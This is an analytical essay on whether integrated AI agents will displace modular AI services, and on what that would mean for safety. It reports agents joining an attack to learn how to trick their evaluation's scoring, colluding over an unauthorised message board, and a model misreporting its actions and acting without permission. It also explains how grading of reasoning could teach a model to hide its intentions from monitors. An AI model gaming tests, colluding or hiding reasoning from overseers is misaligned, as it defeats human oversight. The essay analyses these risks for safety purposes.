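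Some costs would remain, and agents might add others. If applying for jobs becomes easier, for example, employers can receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right candidate, and sellers may disguise their prices to confuse buyers' agents. Easier negotiation doesn't prevent hold-up either, because a contract can still fail to cover an event that nobody foresaw.

*Redrawing the AI Map* adds the question of who is responsible for the result. If a hospital buys a diagnosis from one AI supplier and a treatment plan from another, and lets a third company's agent combine them, someone still has to evaluate and defend the decision. Splitting the work among suppliers makes it less clear who that should be. A buyer may therefore prefer a single supplier even if separate ones are cheaper.

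Dai's copies reduce the cost of conflict within an organisation, while the agents in Shahidi and colleagues' *The Coasean Singularity?* reduce the cost of exchange between organisations. Neither work estimates which reduction will be larger. Dai was also writing about AGI, whereas Shahidi and colleagues explicitly set aside superintelligence. Cheaper contracts could therefore come first and favour separate services for a time, even if Dai is right about what happens later.

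### Ownership, weights and decisions

Concentration in AI could mean that one company owns the systems, that one set of model weights (the learned parameters) performs most of the tasks, or that a single plan directs everything. The arrangements below show that these don't have to occur together.

| Arrangement | Owners | Model weights | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company sells many specialised models | One | Many sets | Separate |
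| Thousands of businesses build services on one model | Many | One set | Separate |
| Rival sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high | Many | May differ | Joint in effect |
| Copies of one AI run a company for its chief executive | One | One set | Joint |

Evidence about the size of firms mostly concerns ownership. Shah expected existing institutions to stop companies from gaining too much power, and worried more about governments that were no longer under their citizens' control. Dai thought competition between countries would weaken such institutions. Hanson suggested removing other things that encourage large technology firms, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. Coase had observed something similar about sales taxes. These measures might keep AI companies smaller and more numerous, but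 they wouldn't stop each company from replacing its own services with one integrated agent.

Model weights tend strongly towards concentration, however well anyone coordinates. A developer pays once to train a model and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a better model. If the better model gets 20% more output from the same computing power, total output rises by a factor of 2.4, provided prices stay the same. Shahidi and colleagues add that if companies need their own large general models to supply good agents, the market for agents will probably become as concentrated as the market for those models.

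In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo argued that even the developer of a single AGI would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. The number of AI workers, or of companies selling their work, is therefore a poor guide to how many different systems are involved. Hadfield and Koh warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that copies used by many firms could make the same mistakes at the same time, so the errors would not average out. An economy with thousands of AI services under many owners could still lack the independent checks that Drexler's safety case requires.

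Decisions can also become joint without common ownership. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of a similar effect in Germany's petrol market after sellers adopted such programs in 2017. Unlike limits on company size, Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion deal with this kind of concentration.

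Ownership can affect the other two. A company that owns many services can train them together, while separate companies would first have to share their data and models. If one model's skills carry over between industries, its owner can enter many of them at little extra cost. Hadfield and Koh describe an earlier economic model, which Koh helped develop, in which an economy can shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones as the cost of keeping different capabilities together falls.

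### Where the comparison breaks down

Theories of the firm are mainly about people's incentives and how much any manager can know, while the end-to-end objection is about what a network learns. If developers merge a speech recogniser and a translator into one network, training can give the two tasks a shared internal representation that suits both. A merger of two companies can't do this, because their employees still have separate brains. The nearest equivalent in business is perhaps a long partnership in which a supplier learns a customer's habits, but the customer's losses still can't directly adjust how the supplier's employees think.

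Hanson's comparison is therefore no evidence against the training claim. A car maker's decision to buy its steel doesn't show whether a translator loses information by working from a transcript. The comparison is also weak evidence against the generality claim, because a network trained on both chemistry and law may acquire abilities that help with each, while a firm doesn't get better at chemistry by learning law.

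Economic history is less reassuring than Hanson suggested for another reason. Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles that keep human firms from growing without limit seem to be intrinsic to people. People communicate slowly, dislike some of their work and know things they can't put into words. Drexler's own account of AI supports part of this. In a table in Baumann's summary, people pass on knowledge by teaching and imitation, while engineers transfer it by copying code and data. If the usual limits on firms come from how people learn and what they want, we can infer little about a firm staffed by copies of an AI from the fact that no human firm has taken over the economy.

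Hayek's argument transfers better, because it concerns information and would apply even if nobody had conflicting interests. Copies of a model start with the same skills and general knowledge, but they see different events at work. Thousands of copies would write far more than any one of them could read, so they would have to summarise, divide the work into areas, or use something like internal prices. A firm run by one AI would therefore need interfaces, and some of these would lose information. Faster communication and larger memories would let each copy take in more, but the copies would also write more as they did more work.

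The comparison is most useful for the displacement claim, because it is about what buyers will pay for. Critics of CAIS still have to show that buyers gain more from integration than they lose by giving up separate parts, but Hanson's side has to show that keeping the work separate will still be worthwhile when the cost of managing a very large system has also fallen.

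## What would follow for safety if integrated agents win?

Ngo thought that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, and he guessed that Drexler would agree. He used this in *Comments on CAIS* to argue that technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services come first. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. He was less confident of this recommendation than of his other claims.

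The argument that better performance from integrated systems makes catastrophe more likely depends on several further steps. Competition has to make people adopt these systems, and the systems have to lack the readable interfaces that let people see what modular services are doing. People then have to stop making the important decisions, and the systems have to pursue long-term goals that conflict with what people want.

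If each of these four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. But this figure is too low if one cause, as competition might, drives several steps. Suppose competition is equally likely to be fierce, making each step 95% likely, or mild, making each step 45% likely. The average for a step is still 70%, but the chance of the whole chain rises to 43%.

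### Adoption under competition

Some dangerous behaviour directly harms the customer, and competition discourages it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that it did so because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Few customers would want an assistant that behaved this way, however capable it was.

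Competition does much less to prevent harm to other people. A company gains from an agent that finishes work sooner, but the public bears most of the risk if nobody can tell what the agent is planning. The first step is therefore most plausible for systems that serve their users well but are hard to inspect.

Integrated agents could also win without performing better. Ngo pointed out that people think in terms of individuals with goals, so researchers may prefer to build a single agent even when another design would be equally good. In 2023, Drexler similarly listed institutional inertia and bragging rights among the bad reasons for building powerful unitary agents.

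### Written reasoning as a readable interface

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can partly replace the interfaces between services, because people and monitoring programs can read it for signs of intended misbehavior. The technology news site TNW (2026) reports that in July 2025 about forty researchers, some from OpenAI and Google, described this as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

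An integrated system can therefore keep a readable channel without separate modules. But the model may also use information it doesn't write down. Waymo's researchers acknowledged this limitation in the steps EMMA writes before it plans a path.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In training guidelines that month, the company said that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

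The rule about graders protects the interface from training. Suppose a grading program lowers the score whenever it finds a bad intention in the reasoning. The model can then score better by leaving the intention out of the text and acting on it anyway. Keeping the reasoning away from graders removes this direct pressure, but some indirect pressure remains, because rewarding a good final answer also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

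OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor, meaning it more often did what people intended. So a model can become better behaved and harder to check at the same time. The improvement in behaviour is good news if the behavioural tests are reliable, but when people can see less of a model's reasoning, they have less evidence about why it behaved well in a test.

The pursuit of efficiency may also make reasoning less readable. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses a more efficient design in which the model doesn't express part of its reasoning in ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the original report had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use of the technique. The incentive to drop readable text exists either way, since Zou and colleagues' teams also ran faster without text messages.

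Some oversight would still be possible without readable text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity as well as its reasoning and actions. But such a system mostly finds the kinds of problems its designers prepared it for, while a person reading a plan in plain words may notice something nobody had thought to look for.

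### Whether people keep the decisions

Ngo predicts that companies will drop a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice, because human approval would then take time and money and bring no benefit. The companies' owners might then tell a single system to maximise shareholder value.

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI. He accepted that machines would take over tactical decisions, such as when to launch defensive missiles or trade shares at high speed, because even a short delay can mean losing. In strategy, he argued, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. If a plan takes 200 working days to carry out and an executive spends one day choosing it, the choice adds only half a percent to the time.

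Drexler thought that even in an emergency, a leader could make a quick gut choice from a list of good options. People can also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses. American nuclear strategy, for example, developed over decades but allows for an immediate counterstrike.

This deals well with delay, but Ngo's executive also raises a problem with the quality of decisions. Suppose an AI offers five plans, with expected profits of £100 million, £98 million, £96 million, £94 million and £92 million. An executive who can't tell them apart and picks one at random loses £4 million on average. One who always takes the AI's first choice loses nothing, but no longer makes a decision in any useful sense.

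Human choice matters more when the plans differ in ways that a single number can't capture. One plan might close a factory, and another might keep it open but take on more debt. Drexler wanted AI systems to offer options in cases like this and let people decide how to weigh benefits and drawbacks that are hard to compare. An owner who has already told the company to maximise shareholder value has settled most of those questions, so the disagreement depends partly on how much people still want to decide for themselves.

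Drexler also expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forced them out, perhaps because they had lost the trust of more powerful people. This exception covers much of what Ngo described, since shareholders could replace executives who may not want to replace themselves. The shareholders would still be human, but they would know much less about the company's daily decisions than the executives did.

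People could also keep the formal right to choose while the AI steers what they choose. Drexler pointed out that developers can train a system to give advice that would turn out well if someone followed it, without training it to get that advice accepted. But he recognised that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

Figures from OpenAI give some evidence of how much autonomy people grant agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were still doing less work than people in June 2026, but that OpenAI's research organisation has since recorded 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. At that ratio, someone who did nothing but check the agents' output would have about two and a half hours for each workday of it. The article also reports that by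 mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and that more researchers were running four or more agents at once.

OpenAI's researchers were giving agents longer and more complex tasks, but they rarely delegated high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to develop or deploy a system. This is roughly the division of labor Drexler predicted. But the agents may not have been good enough at planning yet, in which case Ngo's prediction hasn't been tested. The figures also come from a single AI developer, so they are weak evidence of how much autonomy a bank or a hospital would grant.

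In a second OpenAI case, people took back some control. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff who used it saw failures that the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in a limited form that let users see and control more of what the model was doing.

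Humans can also keep control in a different form. Under the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026, staff respond to alerts instead of approving each step. They are supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. This lets a few people supervise a lot of work, as long as the alerts catch the important problems and 30 minutes is soon enough.

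### Whether the systems have long-term goals

An opaque system that makes its own decisions may still have no long-term goals. Shah's second axis allows for this case. A single network that reads a company's accounts, prepares its tax return and submits it may be impossible to inspect, but it has no long-term goal that would give it a reason to seek power.

Long-term goals could come from the owner's instructions or from training. Ngo noted that many researchers expected to reach superhuman AI by training agents in simulated worlds with few constraints, somewhat as evolution and experience shaped humans. He thought such agents would not be bounded even if people later used them as services. By 2023 Drexler was less worried about this route, because language models had learned a lot about the world with relatively little training through action.

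About two years after his first summary, Shah argued that Drexler's separation of learning from doing might not give people warning of a harmful plan. A system would have to learn new skills before it could carry out the plan, but people might not notice the learning. The system could read about the relevant subjects until it was confident of success, without having to practise the plan and fail.

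A goal with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler's report cites a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess might have reason to turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. A safe limit therefore has to cover a system's use of time and resources as well as its subject. Drexler wanted training to penalise the resources a system consumes and its effects outside the task.

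OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 how far a system may go for a short-term goal. During a cybersecurity evaluation, several hundred of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarised the findings under the same title. The most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials.

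The agents sought access and resources, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but apparently to do well on a test. Drexler could answer, probably correctly, that their training hadn't penalised such behaviour enough. But the case still shows that a system can do serious harm without long-term goals. Long-term goals would make things worse, because they could give a system reason to keep the access and resources it gained after its task ended, while a system that aims only to complete its present task has no such reason.

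### Whether separate services would have been safer

Even if integrated agents are dangerous, a collection of services might not have been safe. Much of Drexler's safety case relies on services checking one another, which works only if they don't collude. He argued that developers can easily prevent collusion and listed conditions that make collusion difficult, but the agents in the July attack met only the first condition.

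| What makes collusion difficult | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many participants | About 1,200 used the unauthorised message board |
| The plan fails unless everyone takes part | About 500 of these agents didn't join the attack, and it went ahead anyway |
| Participants with different histories and opposed objectives | One developer, one evaluation and mostly one model |
| Single decisions that the others can't observe | A week of shared messages |
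| Little common knowledge of the situation | Agents pooled what they had learned |

Having many agents improves safety only when a single agent can spoil a harmful plan. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 99% chance of keeping quiet about a deception, the chance that they all do is about six in a million. But if each has a 1% chance of starting an unauthorised channel, at least one is almost certain to do so. In July one agent set up the message board, and within a few hours more than 50 had posted on it.

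Drexler was writing about question-answering systems with separate roles and limited information. The July agents had the same developer and worked in the same setting, so their behaviour doesn't refute his argument about diverse systems. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, which shows that agents running on different models can cooperate. But both models came from OpenAI and were probably similar in many ways.

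The case does challenge Drexler's assumption that developers could control what information reached each system. The July agents found a way to communicate even though they were in separate test environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. Services from several developers would be less alike, but they would need to be connected to work together, and each connection would be another channel to monitor.

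The agents also cooperated more closely than their separate tasks required. Some ended their own attempts early so that the others could learn from the result. But Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so most of this collusion was not the planned deception that Drexler discussed. OpenAI's disclosure rules now cover unapproved coordination between AI systems even when it causes no harm, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

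Services may be risky as a group even if they don't collude. Drexler himself thought that a large market of AI services would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because useful systems stay in operation and get more computing power. He called these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and argued that they don't amount to a will. A market without a will won't plan to stop people from changing it, but people may still find it hard to restrain if many of them depend on it.

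*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), develops this concern. It cites Drexler as a precedent for the idea that general intelligence may first appear in a network of more limited agents, which it calls a patchwork AGI. For example, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them and an orchestrator could write the report, although none of the four could do the whole job alone.

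Drexler saw this division of labour mainly as an aid to safety, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody will notice when such a network becomes generally intelligent. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network may have no developer and no release date. Its abilities could jump if someone introduces a better orchestrator. And when a network causes harm, so many agents may have contributed that nobody can say who was responsible. On these points a unified agent is the safer design, since one company builds it and can test it as a whole.

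They are mainly concerned with networks that form spontaneously. Drexler's proposal was closer to a modular system built deliberately, whose developers have the chance to include safeguards. They suggest four layers of protection for spontaneous networks: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. One layer can compensate for another's failure only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

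### Accepting a performance cost for safety

If integrated systems are better but more dangerous, society could choose safer systems that perform worse, which would be easiest if the difference were small. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. With a fixed supply of computing power, the company would get about 17% less work from those models. If the work that AI can do with a given amount of computation doubled every year, a developer would make up this loss in about three months. A developer with a six-month lead over its rivals could therefore adopt the monitoring and stay ahead.

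Developers have made bigger sacrifices than this, at least for short periods. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. However, these decisions followed alarming incidents or test results, and each company could reverse its own decision.

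Ngo doubted that such a limit would last. He expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would work harder at improving themselves. Preventing people from building them would then require global coordination, which he thought it unwise to rely on.

OpenAI has described the same difficulty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, write that another pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They want shared standards so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind, and propose that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds.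 The main requirement for the first threshold would be that people can monitor the model.

A standard like this would regulate how readable a system is and leave its architecture to the developer. An integrated agent could pass if its reasoning remained open to inspection, while a set of services that exchanged unreadable vectors might fail. This may be more practical than requiring modular design, since a developer could satisfy a rule about modules by training them together until the boundaries had little effect. But it would require a reliable way to measure readability in systems that may behave differently when tested.

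The leading companies have taken some steps towards agreement. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for laws that require risk assessments and independent testing. Neither plan fully answers Ngo, because a body of three companies can't bind other companies, and a national law can't bind developers abroad.

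Drexler was more hopeful, because he thought AI services would make dangerous agents easier to prevent. Services could help governments coordinate and detect forbidden projects, if people had the political will. He also expected very capable services to exist before any comparable agent did, which would give people time to build strong defences. He argued that if safe development is nearly as fast as unsafe development, the remaining danger comes mostly from bad actors.

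Dai saw no reason to expect this period of preparation. As soon as the services were good enough, someone who wanted a decisive advantage could connect them into an agent or use them to design one. Shah suggested that Drexler would expect such an agent to give its owner little advantage, because it would be hardly more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai answered that Drexler's report discusses special defences against agents at length, which would be unnecessary if agents were hardly stronger than services.

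If the performance gap between integrated agents and modular services is small, cautious developers lose little, and someone who breaks the rules gains little. As the gap grows, cautious developers give up more and a single violator becomes more dangerous, so the world would need strict enforcement most when developers had the strongest reasons to resist it.
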